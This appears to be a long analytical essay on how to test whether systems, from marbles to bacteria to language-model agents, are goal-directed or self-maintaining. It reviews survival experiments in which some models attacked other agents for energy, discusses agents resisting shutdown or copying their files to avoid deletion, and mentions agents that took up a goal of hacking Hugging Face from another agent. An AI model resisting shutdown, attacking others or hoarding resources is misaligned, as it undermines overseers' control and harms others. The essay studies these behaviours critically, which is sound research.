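Blocking the route rules out the marble as goal-directed without any theory of value or mistakes. If someone puts a barrier across Flint's valley, the ball comes to rest against it, because it would first have to go uphill and has no energy to do so at rest. A sufficiently intelligent robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom would lift it over the barrier.

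Other settling systems do get past barriers. When a landslide dams a river, the water rises until it spills over the lowest point, and it may reach the sea by a new channel. The water can also start as rain anywhere in the catchment, so the river shows persistence and both kinds of plasticity. The marble in Bedau's example, which sits in a bowl floating on a pond, could also pass the test if waves jolted it over a low barrier.

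Testing with false signals helps here because the river receives no signal about where the sea is, so there is none to falsify. The square-root program has the reverse pattern. A wrong slope sends it to the wrong number, but a ridge in the curve stops it just as a barrier stops the marble.

| System | Returns after a push | Gets past a block | Responds to a false signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | Yes | No | No |
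| River | Yes | Often | No |
| Square-root program | Yes, within its basin | No | Yes |
| Thermostat | Yes | No, if the boiler fails | Yes |
| Robot moving a ball | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The program and the thermostat get the same results, so anyone who concludes from these tests that the thermostat has a goal must conclude the same about the program. That may be acceptable on the cybernetic account, since both work by correcting an error.

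Some settling systems can pass all three tests. If the program also made random jumps, it would eventually get over a low ridge, and a false slope would still mislead it. The tester can detect this by raising the ridge in stages. With small random jumps, the program's average crossing time grows roughly exponentially with the ridge's height, while the robot needs only a little longer to lift the ball higher. For a software agent, the tester can lengthen the workaround. If the agent has ten commands and only one sequence of three gets past the block, trying sequences at random takes 1,000 attempts on average, and a sequence of six takes a million. An agent that regularly finds the longer sequence within a few dozen attempts is not just trying sequences at random.

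## Does the system keep itself going? Turning the organisational account into a test

A robot that lifts a ball over a barrier passes all the tests so far, but it would be no worse off if it left the ball where it was, whereas a bacterium that stops finding food eventually dies. On the organisational account, this difference determines whether a system has goals of its own. A test for it must establish how the system's activity helps keep the system going, which requires some knowledge of its parts as well as its behaviour.

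### Constraints and closure

The account begins by distinguishing processes from constraints. A process is a change that uses up, produces or moves something, such as a chemical reaction. A constraint is a structure that limits the possible outcomes of a process and stays the same while the process happens. Mossio and Bich give the example of an inclined plane, which directs a ball but doesn't depend on the ball to exist. In a cell, an enzyme is a constraint because it speeds up a reaction and is still there afterwards. The reacting molecules are not constraints, because the reaction turns them into something else.

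One constraint depends on another if the second channels a process that produces or repairs the first. A cell's membrane, for example, holds enzymes and raw materials close enough together to react. Some of these enzymes make the fatty molecules from which the cell builds its membrane, so the membrane and the enzymes depend on each other. The enzymes break down over time, and the cell replaces them using ribosomes, which are partly protein and so need replacing too. Metabolism, the network of reactions that the enzymes control, supplies the energy and materials for this construction.

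Closure of constraints means that these dependences form loops. According to Bich, the production or upkeep of every constraint C′ in the network depends on another constraint C″, which in turn depends on C′, either directly or through further constraints. If we drew an arrow from each constraint to those it helps to produce, we could follow the arrows from the membrane back to the membrane. The cell isn't self-sufficient, since it must still take in food and expel waste, but it produces many of the structures that control this flow.

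An engine's cylinder and piston are constraints because they make expanding gas do work instead of merely spreading heat. The engine lacks closure because none of that work goes into making cylinders and pistons. The water cycle also lacks closure, even though it is a loop in which clouds turn into rain, rain into rivers and lakes, and lakes into clouds again. The slope of the ground channels the water, and the cycle did not produce the slope. Mossio and Bich acknowledge that a river digs its own bed, but reply that the cycle would continue even if the river didn't, so the digging is not one of the cycle's conditions of existence.

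### From closure to purpose

Mossio and Bich use closure to argue that a system's own continuation is its goal. The system's activity helps produce the conditions the system needs to exist, so the effects of that activity help explain why the system exists. Explaining something by its effects is explaining it by a purpose, and here no designer or user supplies the purpose. As with feedback, no cause has to come after its effect. An enzyme that helps build the membrane today preserves the conditions the cell needs to make more of that enzyme tomorrow.

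The organisational account also derives a standard of success from the fact that the system has to behave in certain ways or it will cease to exist. This is the weakest step. A sand dune would disappear if the wind stopped bringing sand, but the wind would not have failed at anything. A cell and the processes that maintain it depend on each other, but it isn't obvious why that should mean the cell ought to behave in those ways. A tester can do without this step, because whether a system's activity maintains it is a factual question, even if the answer doesn't tell us how the system ought to behave.

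Mossio and Bich consider closure "highly unlikely" outside biology, because a network of constraints that rebuild one another would need very complex chemistry. They know of no clear non-living examples except theoretical and computer models. If someone made a real one, Mossio and Bich would place it at the edge of biology and accept that it had a purpose.

This argument is about chemical networks, and it doesn't rule out a factory of robots that repaired and rebuilt one another. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) state that closure does not depend on what a system is made of. They would count a synthetic system as an agent if it regenerated its own constraints, had standards based on its own survival and could act in anticipation. They add that today's machines still get their repair and goals mostly from outside.

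### Why closure may not be enough

Bich's 2024 revision responds to two weaknesses in the original account. Closure may include too much, because some philosophers think a whirlpool or a flame constrains the flow that sustains it. It also leaves out most of what organisms do. A cell with closure and nothing else would make all its parts all the time, which no real cell has the resources to do. In *Biological Organization*, Bich gives the example of the bacterium *Synechococcus*, which gets energy from photosynthesis and also captures nitrogen. The oxygen from photosynthesis poisons the enzyme that captures nitrogen, so the bacterium uses an internal clock to photosynthesise by day and capture nitrogen by night.

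This kind of regulation requires constraints that act on other constraints. A simple enzyme works whenever its raw materials are present, whereas a kinase can switch other enzymes on or off in response to signals. On Bich's revised account, a system acts purposefully if controllers like the kinase adjust its activity to maintain it. A flame can't regulate itself this way because it has at most one constraint, so it has no constraint that could act on another. Some researchers argue that ecosystems have closure without regulation, but nobody has shown that they could not have both, so their status remains open.

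To analyse a case, Bich recommends identifying the condition that affects the system, the action the system takes, the controllers responsible, what they change in the parts that do the producing, and how the result helps maintain the system. Suppose *E. coli* runs out of glucose but has lactose around it. The condition is the change of food, and the action is to start digesting lactose. The controllers are two proteins that respond to the levels of the two sugars. They switch on the genes for the enzymes that digest lactose, and digesting it gives the cell the energy to keep itself going.

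### Three checks

These definitions suggest three checks that a tester could run.

In the **decay check**, the tester stops one of the system's activities and sees whether the system's own parts decay as a result. Everything decays eventually, so the tester has to compare how fast the parts decay with and without the activity. A machine left in a shed will rust, but it would probably rust just as fast if it were running. The tester also has to wait long enough, because constraints wear out and regenerate at different rates, as López-Díaz and Gershenson emphasise. By stopping activities one at a time, the tester can find which parts depend on which and look for loops of dependence.

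In the **threat check**, an experimenter threatens something the system needs in order to exist and observes whether the system's activity changes in a way that restores what was threatened. This check needs two controls. The first is a harmless change of similar size, which shows whether the system reacts to disturbances in general. The second is to block the response. If the response was helping, the system should then fare worse.

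The standard check tests whether the system's own survival or a designer sets the standard for success. One way to find out is to change the target. A thermostat works just as well when someone resets it from 20 degrees to 10, but if someone could reset a person's body temperature from 37 degrees to 30, the person would soon be in danger.

An engineer could build a device that wrongly passes the standard check by blowing itself up whenever it misses its target. Its survival would depend on hitting the target, but only because the engineer designed it that way. The decay check would help here, because hitting the target doesn't produce or repair the device's parts.

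### A flame, a bacterium, a thermostat and a language model

| System | Do its parts decay when it stops? | Does it act to restore what it needs? | Does its survival set the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | Yes, at once | No | Only if it has a standard at all |
| Bacterium | Yes, though spores can last for years | Yes | Mostly |
| Thermostat | No | No, apart from any battery warning | No |
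| Deployed language model | No | Possibly, if it has the tools | No |

Mossio and Bich quote the philosopher Mark Bickhard's description of how a candle flame maintains itself. It stays hot enough to burn, vaporises wax into fuel, and creates air currents that bring in oxygen and remove waste. Cooling the flame stops all of this. But the flame doesn't burn more slowly to save wax when the candle gets short. Mossio and Bich leave open whether the flame constrains itself. If it does, they would concede that it has a purpose in a minimal sense, but Bich's revision would still exclude it.

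The bacterium passes the test most clearly. An antibiotic that blocks protein production stops it from replacing worn-out enzymes, and the lactose example shows it responding to a threat. Some bacteria, however, can form spores that survive for long periods with almost no activity. Bich mentions them as a partial exception to the rule that organisms cannot shut down. Someone who tested a spore might conclude that it was inert.

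A thermostat can be switched off all summer and still work perfectly in the autumn. It responds to room temperature, which its existence doesn't normally depend on. In a room hot enough to melt its casing, turning off the boiler would protect it, but it would also have turned off the boiler at 21 degrees, when it was in no danger. A thermostat that flashes when its battery is low does respond to a threat to its own operation, and its owner may then replace the battery. But its designers added the warning to keep the house warm, so it still fails the standard check.

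A language model consists of its weights, the numbers fixed by training, and it runs on hardware that other people power, cool and repair. Its weights stay the same even if it answers no questions for a month. If the operator maintains the model only because it is useful, then answering questions does help to keep it in existence, but a popular brand of knife also stays in production because people find it useful.

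A virus is a better comparison. In López-Díaz and Gershenson's account, a virus cannot regenerate its own constraints, but it can take part in a larger organisation with its host. Likewise, a model does not maintain itself alone, but it might form a self-maintaining system with the company that runs it. The tester should therefore decide what counts as part of the system before running the checks.

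The threat check could give a different result. A model that can only write text has few ways to protect itself, but an agent with access to its own files might copy them after reading that someone plans to delete it. Experiments with agents that can run out of resources test this more directly. Even if the agent passed the check, its standard of success would still come from the people who trained and instructed it, and retraining it to answer in rhyme would not endanger it.

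Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, conclude that machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency of their own, and that any agency they appear to have reflects the humans who created them. This fits the results of the checks on current models' upkeep, but it is less convincing as a claim about everything a machine might pursue. For example, the CoinRun agents learned in training to run past the coin, which was not what their trainers wanted.

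### Degrees of self-maintenance

The flame passes the decay check but fails the threat check, while an agent that guarded its files against deletion would do the reverse. Neither obviously maintains itself more than the other.

*A Matter of Time* handles such cases with a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. López-Díaz and Gershenson start from a diagram of a system that makes and assembles its own parts, then delete relations to get diagrams of simpler systems. One system ranks above another if it has all the other's relations and at least one more. If each has a relation the other lacks, neither ranks higher.

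They use this approach to distinguish four conditions:

- Autonomy means that a system regenerates its own constraints.
- Goal-directedness, in a narrower sense than the one used here, means that its activity favours its continued viability.
- Agency means that it adjusts its dealings with the environment in anticipation of what may happen.
- Open-endedness means that it can change the variables and standards on which its future viability depends.

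The organisational account can therefore give degrees of goal-directedness, but as a profile across several dimensions rather than on a single scale. López-Díaz and Gershenson call their proposed measures provisional.

A tester could score a system by listing what it needs to keep running and counting how many of those items its own activity maintains. For an agent on a rented server, the list might be its running program, its files, the hardware, the electricity and the rental contract. An agent that restarts its program after a crash and restores its files from a backup maintains two out of five. If the tester split the hardware into processors, memory and disks, the same agent would score two out of seven, so these scores are useful only for comparing systems on the same list.

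### Molecules that make one another

In *On the naturalisation of teleology*, García-Valdecasas (2021) criticises autopoiesis, a theory from the early 1970s on which living things are networks of processes that produce themselves. His example is an autocatalytic set in which molecule A speeds up the production of B, B speeds up the production of C, and C speeds up the production of A. The set seems to fit the theory, except that it has no physical boundary. Francisco Varela, one of the theory's founders, held that the process matters and not the materials, so García-Valdecasas thinks it somewhat arbitrary to exclude the set for lacking a membrane. But he doesn't think the set has a purpose, because new molecules of A don't benefit the old ones and "the set" is an abstraction that can't benefit from anything.

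The example is also a problem for closure of constraints, although García-Valdecasas does not use it against that account. Catalysts are constraints, and these three depend on one another in a loop. Mossio and Bich could accept that a real set of this kind has a minimal purpose. A more plausible answer, from Bich's revision, is that the set has no regulation. If its molecules break down over time, it passes the decay check. But it fails the threat check, because its reactions only slow down when its raw materials run low.

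García-Valdecasas's main objection to closure is that it doesn't identify anyone who benefits. He points out that being necessary for something is different from having it as a purpose, since hearts are necessary for heart attacks. A defender can reply that heart attacks don't help to maintain the body. The demand for a beneficiary is harder to meet, but it is hard to test, like Bedau's requirement that a goal be good for something. It is unclear what experiment could distinguish a network that maintains itself for its own benefit from one that just maintains itself.

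His preferred alternative, Terrence Deacon's theory of teleodynamics, does suggest an experiment. Deacon imagines an autocatalytic set with a by-product that assembles into a shell. The shell encloses the catalysts and stops them from using up all their materials. If it breaks open where materials are plentiful, the reactions start again and build a new shell. A flame, by contrast, burns until its fuel is gone. As part of the threat check, a tester could therefore also ask whether the system limits its own consumption before its supplies run out. Deacon's hypothetical system would, though apparently without the kind of separate controller that Bich requires.

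### Whether agency explains anything

In *Biological agency*, published in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) reject the idea that organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They argue that it is useless to say that a wound heals because the organism has the goal of healing, since nobody can add or remove the goal and see what changes. Feedback between signalling molecules explains how the wound heals, and natural selection explains why the feedback works as it does. They also object to the claim that an organism as a whole controls its parts, because an experimenter testing it would have to disturb the whole without disturbing any part, which is impossible.

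In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball complains that DiFrisco and Gawne have attacked a broad target, though he agrees that the boldest claims they criticise would need strong evidence. The organisational account is not their easiest target, since they accept that the parts of a cell can depend on one another and so maintain the cell. But they also observe that such accounts define agency by cellular processes that biologists can explain without mentioning agency. The decay and threat checks interfere only with particular parts and conditions, so they are the ordinary kind of experiment that DiFrisco and Gawne recommend.

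The threat check does have to account for another of their points, that many non-living systems switch between different patterns of behaviour. The rolling currents in a heated layer of liquid, for example, can change their pattern when conditions change. A switch is therefore not enough to show regulation, and the tester also has to show that it restores something the system needs.

### Goals that harm their holder

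A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually leaves its barbed sting in the skin and dies. Stinging seems as goal-directed as anything a bee does, but it doesn't help the bee maintain itself. DiFrisco and Gawne describe a similar case in *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials. The males mate so frantically in the breeding season that they become anaemic, bleed internally and die soon afterwards. Males lived longer when researchers kept them from mating.

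One reply is that the bee is part of a larger system, the colony, which its sting helps to maintain. Mossio and Bich do not object in principle to closed systems made up of organisms. A researcher could test this reply by removing the bees that guard a hive and seeing whether others take over. But the researcher has to choose the larger system in advance, because otherwise even a torpedo might pass the test as part of the navy that fired it.

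The marsupials don't have a colony, so defenders of the account have to treat parents and offspring as parts of one organisation that continues over time. Artiga and Martínez (2016), in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, argue that any plausible way of handling traits that benefit only the next generation turns the account into a version of its rival, the etiological theory, which explains functions by their history. If they are right, experiments on a present-day organism aren't enough to establish what each of its traits is for, because the tester would also have to know the traits' history.

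An AI agent could sacrifice itself for a goal, for instance by shutting itself down to free memory for other agents working on the same task. That would be evidence that it was pursuing the task, even though it did not preserve itself.

### Self-preservation as a purpose and as a means

An agent may also preserve itself without having a purpose in the organisational sense. The company's repair agent can't fix software while it is switched off, so if its goal is to keep the automatic check passing, it has a reason to avoid being switched off. Most long-term goals provide a similar reason. This kind of self-preservation is instrumental, because survival is a means to something else. A bacterium's self-maintenance is constitutive, because on the organisational account, to have a purpose just is to carry out the activity that keeps it in existence. The bacterium doesn't need to want or represent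 anything.

A tester can check whether an agent's self-preservation is instrumental by making survival conflict with the agent's other goal. Suppose the repair agent resists shutdown. The company could offer an equally capable replacement and let the agent verify that it works. The company could also create a situation in which the agent's own memory use makes the check fail. An agent that cares only about the check should accept the replacement in the first situation and shut itself down in the second.

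If the system still resists shutdown, it may value survival for its own sake, or it may be copying stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. In either case, its self-maintenance would not be constitutive, because technicians would still be looking after its hardware. The distinction matters to the company because a good replacement removes an instrumental reason to resist shutdown but gives an agent that values its own survival no reason to cooperate.

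## When language-model agents must pay to stay running

A language-model agent normally pays nothing for the computing it uses, so its success at a task doesn't directly affect how long it can run. Atsushi Masumori, Takashi Ikegami and their colleagues in Tokyo changed this in two experiments, one on a simulated grid and one on the open internet. These are probably the closest anyone has come to testing AI systems for self-maintenance. An agent that works to keep running in such an experiment may be maintaining itself, preserving itself as a means to some other goal, or repeating survival stories from its training text.

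### Foraging on a grid

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents on a 30 by 30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple programs compete for resources. Moving one square used 2 units of energy, waiting used 1, and stepping on an energy source added 50. An agent that ran out of energy died, meaning the simulation removed it.

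The prompt explained these rules but contained no instruction to survive. It still wasn't neutral, because it used the words "die" and "kill". The example printed in the paper also gives the agent's age as "steps survived" and includes a request for the agent's "thoughts and feelings".

The researchers tested eight models, all several generations old by late 2026. When an agent was alone on the grid, every model gathered energy, and did so two to three times as well when given a list of positions instead of a map drawn in text characters. GPT-4.1 built up nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps, although moving at every step would have used only 400. This looks more like maximising energy than staying alive, but the model may have treated the number as a score. In a later experiment, GPT-4.1 mini behaved more like a homeostat. Its agents settled down once they had plenty of energy and the population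 had reached its limit, while GPT-4o's agents kept exploring.

Masumori and Ikegami also report that agents reproduced spontaneously. They tested unlimited reproduction only with GPT-4o mini, because a growing population is expensive to run. Energy was plentiful, few agents died, and the population grew exponentially. Reproducing used 150 units of energy, and most agents did it almost as soon as they had enough, which left them with very little. That is an odd choice for an agent that puts its own survival first. A simpler explanation is that the prompt printed in the paper lists "reproduce" among six actions, so a system picking at random would also reproduce soon after reaching 150 units. Growth curves are weak evidence in any case. In a different resource game, *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) found that simple rule-following agents could match some of the overall resource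 and attack patterns of language-model populations.

Foraging keeps an agent in the simulation, but the agent's energy is only a number in the researchers' program, and no part of the model decays when that number falls. The researchers could instead have written a rule that removed agents with too much energy. On the organisational account, then, the agents were not maintaining themselves. It remains open whether they pursued survival as a goal or repeated familiar stories about it.

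### Attacks and poison

Masumori and Ikegami created extreme scarcity by placing two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. An agent that stood still would last about 20 steps, and killing the other for its energy would at most double that. In another experiment they told an agent to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. The route was either safe or crossed a poison area, and the prompt warned that stepping on the poison would soon kill the agent.

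| Model | Attacked under scarcity | Attacked when told it was in a game | Complied on the safe route | Complied on the poisoned route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
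| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. The paper concludes that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each condition had only six trials.

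One attacker sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive." An agent trying to survive might write this, but so might a model continuing a survival story. When the game condition added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" and left the energy rule unchanged, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 per cent. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign of a genuine survival instinct behind the model's usual aggression, since the aggression mostly disappears when the model thinks it is playing. It is at least as likely that the added sentence changed the kind of story the model was continuing. The difference could also be due to chance. If there were six trials in each condition, GPT-4o attacked in five without the sentence and one with it, and Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.08.

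The poison results are hard to interpret for another reason. Most models advanced 14 squares on the safe route, but even those with 100 per cent compliance advanced only about 6.7 on the poisoned route. They probably died on the way, so "compliance" seems to mean entering the poison, not reaching the treasure. An agent pursuing only the treasure would have had little reason to enter. A better test would let the agent reach the treasure just before the poison killed it. An agent pursuing only the treasure should then cross, while one that put survival first should still refuse.

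Whether an agent stays running can depend heavily on the rest of its goal, as Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) show in *The Energy Society*. They deducted energy from five small models for every token generated, and deactivated any model that reached zero until another agent donated energy to it. The prompts told the agents to stay active, so the study can't show whether they would try to survive without being told. In the main experiment, agents told to maximise their own energy never donated any. When told to maximise the group's total, the agent running Gemma 4 E4B spent 29 per cent of its actions on donations. It ran out of energy in 40 per cent of those runs, but never did when told to maximise its own energy.

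This fits the idea that survival was a means to the assigned goal, but the donations were a poor way to reach that goal. Almost all of them went to the two largest models, which spent more than twice the energy they earned. The agents may have been following a familiar pattern of helping those in need without working out whether it would raise the total.

Wording can have an even larger effect. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents shared a simulated lake and voted on a law that could remove one of them. They volunteered to be removed 91 per cent of the time with one sentence added to the prompt, and 2.5 per cent of the time with another. The paper concludes that the agents had almost no stable disposition.

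### Six agents with $600 each

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) moved the experiment to the internet. From late March 2026, they ran six agents for about twelve weeks: two on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4 and one on the open model Gemma 4. Each agent had online tools, memory files and a budget of $600, from which the system deducted the cost of every model call. An agent that ran out of money counted as dead. The agents had no assigned task.

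The first agent, called sami, wrote essays and a blog, and another composed more than a thousand pieces of music. The agents warned one another about a fraudulent job marketplace and kept records of how much to trust each contact. They also designed a procedure for moving an encrypted copy of an agent to a new machine once the others agreed that its host had failed.

No agent earned enough to keep running after its $600 ran out, so from 9 May the researchers gave each one $15 a day. In mid-June a stranger paid $5 for a collection of essays by the agent sami, enough to run it for eight hours at that rate. The paper calls this the first income an agent earned outside any task the researchers assigned. A post on sami's blog, samiopenlife, titled *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, also reports a $50 contract to build a bot. The post's spending figure equals 79 days at $30 a day, but the paper's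 figures imply that sami had spent about $1,140 by then. On either figure, sami's earnings covered less than 5 per cent of its costs.

The threat of death also became much weaker. Under the allowance, an agent that overspent stopped only until its budget reset at 7 the next morning, according to samiopenlife's *What $15 a Day Buys You*. The researchers kept the agents running, and samiopenlife's *The Agent in the Paper Is Not Me* shows that sami was still publishing in August.

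### Who was maintaining the agents?

OpenLife's builders started from OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform whose default instructions included "do not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". In late April they removed this clause, along with a habit of staying silent when idle, and described the agent instead as "artificial life, living in the real world". The share of messages that the agents sent spontaneously rose steeply afterwards, though Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this effect from their other changes. Their measure is also broad, because it counts a message as spontaneous if nobody had written to the agent in the previous 15 minutes. It could therefore include messages sent after a timer woke the agent.

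Removing a ban on self-preservation is different from giving an agent a goal of surviving, but at least one agent, sami openlife, seems to have received such a goal as well. Its diary post *$600 to Live* reports that on its third day its creator told it to earn its own living or die when the money ran out. In *Day 6*, it describes looking for paid programming work after someone called it complacent for having earned nothing. The same post reports that someone advised it to write about itself, and that its essay about dying every 30 minutes got 59 views when its news summaries had got three at most. A language model's diary is weak evidence about its motives, but these are reports of what people told it. If the reports are accurate, its search for income and its essays about death both followed human prompting.

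People also did much of the upkeep, including creating accounts, repairing failures, paying the bills and making changes that the agents requested. Early on, a timer woke sami every five minutes through the night, and the agent spent most of its daily budget on going back to sleep. The researchers solved this by lengthening the interval, and only later let the agent set it. They kept adding tools and processes during the run. They defend this as part of the method, since they wanted to build a system that could persist and learn what it needed, and they state that OpenLife was not a controlled experiment. But without a control group, nobody can tell which activities depended on the budget. The researchers could have run identical agents with unlimited funds and checked whether they also wrote essays, made music and tried to sell a book.

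To pass the threat check from the previous section, the agents would also have to fare worse when someone blocked their response. Blocking sami's book sale would have made almost no difference, because the allowance would have kept the agent running anyway.

The memory files are a better candidate for self-maintenance. The model retains nothing between sessions, so the system starts each session by giving it files that describe its identity and how it should act, and the agent rewrites those files for the next session. Each session helps to produce the conditions for a later one, which resembles closure on a small scale. But the files would survive unchanged if the agent stopped writing, and the loop doesn't produce the model, the server or the program that starts the agent. Masumori and colleagues don't claim closure or artificial life. They observe that a model can be good at solving problems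 people give it but much worse at finding the problems it would have to solve to keep itself running.

### The same rule under meaningless names

A renaming control would help to show whether an agent is pursuing survival as a goal or following a survival story suggested by the wording. In the grid world, the prompt could call energy "dax" and each energy source a "wug", and replace "you die" with "you receive no more turns". The amounts of energy gained and lost would stay the same. A tester should also run versions in which reaching zero energy has no effect, and tell the agent this clearly in the prompt.

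| Version | Words in the prompt | Effect of reaching zero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Energy, death | No more turns |
| Renamed | Dax, no more turns | No more turns |
| Story only | Energy, "death" as the name for reaching zero | None |
| Neither | Dax | None |

An agent that repeats survival stories should forage and attack about as much in the story-only version as in the original, and much less in the renamed one. If the agent is instead working to keep getting turns, its behaviour should drop off in the story-only version and stay about the same in the renamed one. The tester can then add a task and vary whether the agent needs more turns to complete it. If the agent stops gathering dax when the task no longer requires more turns, it probably wanted them only as a means to complete the task.

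A capable model may still recognise the renamed rule as a survival game and fill in the survival story itself. Mismatched words would reduce this problem, for instance if the prompt used "death" for an event that gave the agent extra turns. A model might also collect whatever the prompt counts, so the tester should include a second counter that has no effect. An agent that misunderstands the rule will look indifferent to survival, so the tester should ask it to predict how many turns it has left. Six trials would be too few, because a tester needs about 30 trials of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the attack rate from 83 to 50 per cent.

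Masumori and Ikegami tried a small part of this. In preliminary runs, they replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack", and found similar behaviour. This makes it unlikely that the word "kill" caused the attacks, but they did not change the rest of the survival vocabulary.

No study from 2026 appears to have renamed the whole energy rule, though some have separated wording from structure in other settings. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests language models on social dilemmas, includes versions that keep the formal game but remove the story. It also found that models chose more selfishly when explicit numerical payoffs were added to the story. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that models reproduce some classic psychology results only when the prompt names the experiment. Research on shutdown avoidance has a similar gap. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li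 and colleagues, 2026) found self-preserving behaviour in 26.4 per cent of episodes across 15 models. However, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that the studies it reviews cannot yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns that the scenarios trigger.

A model's self-preservation could be a real goal even if it came from the training text. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models on statements about what they are, such as their weights or a single running instance. The statements contained no preferences or actions, yet the models became more likely to reject operations that would end whatever they had learned to identify with. A model could similarly learn from stories that survival matters, and then pursue it in situations that no story describes. The renaming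 control can show whether a behaviour depends on the story's words, but not where the behaviour came from.

No result from the control could show self-maintenance in the organisational sense, because dax, like energy, is not part of the agent. Testing for that would require an agent whose own work pays for, repairs or replaces what it runs on, and its builders would have to stop doing those things for it.

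## Scoring behaviour by how well a goal predicts it

Returning to course, varying the route and maintaining oneself are separate patterns of behaviour, and each needs its own test. A more general test is to assume that a system has some goal and see how well that assumption predicts its behaviour. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and AI researchers have turned it into formulas that produce a single score.

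### Dennett's intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways of predicting behaviour. From the physical stance, we reason from a thing's composition and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will do what its designers built it to do, which is how we know when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Someone who knows nothing about programming can use the intentional stance to predict that a chess computer won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so. Dennett thinks any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict like this, in many situations, really has beliefs and desires.

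Dennett points out that we can predict even a lectern's behaviour by assuming it has a goal. If we describe it as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. But we already knew that it would, so Dennett argues that the supposed desire gives us no new predictive power. With people and chess computers, assuming a goal often lets us predict things that we have no other practical way of predicting.

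In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) considers the stance increasingly useful for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, after getting it from another AI agent rather than a person.

To turn the stance into a test, we need a baseline for judging predictions based on the goal. Researchers have tried mechanical rules and pure chance.

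### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares goals and mechanical rules as explanations for the path of a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An "agent" explanation says that the triangle was taking the best route to one of the balloons, with some mistakes. A "device" explanation says that it chose each move by a fixed rule based only on its last move and what was directly in front of it, also with some mistakes. Even a device this simple has about 280 trillion possible rules.

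Each kind of explanation gives the observed path a probability, averaged over all the goals or all the rules. If we call these averages A for agents and D for devices, and assume that both kinds are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

Probability that the system is an agent = A / (A + D)

| Path | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
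| Straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Towards one balloon, then another | Agent | 700 trillion to 1 |
| 100 random steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy path to a balloon was stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect one, because that balloon was hard to reach and the path contained many more moves. A weakness of the method is that the formula has to divide the probability between the two explanations even when neither predicts the path well, as with the random path, so a result of "device" may just mean that neither fitted. The result also depends on which explanations the tester includes. The path that changed balloons was classed as an agent's only because the researchers had allowed for changes of goal. Without that allowance, the device explanation came out as much more probable.

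A system can be an agent in this sense without planning. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat is a borderline case because the mechanical description, "heat when the room is too cold", is about as simple as the goal, "keep the room near the set temperature".

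### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead compare a goal's predictions with chance, using a measure they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and it goes left or right.

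The tester begins with a causal model, a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. In the mouse example, the cheese's position affects the mouse's decision, and the two together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. The tester then proposes a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

A mouse that wants cheese may still make mistakes, so the tester needs predictions for every level of competence. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, with randomness measured by entropy. In the mouse's case, these policies choose each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × utility), where β represents how rational the mouse is. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, at high values it nearly always chooses the better option, and at negative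 values it tends to choose the worse one.

MEG is the improvement over chance that the best-predicting member of this family achieves:

MEG(π) = max over π′ in the family of E[ Σ ( log π′(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, d is a decision, s is the information available to the system when it makes that decision, and n is the number of options. The sum is over all the decisions, and E is the average over what happens when the system follows π. If the logarithms are to base 2, the result is in bits.

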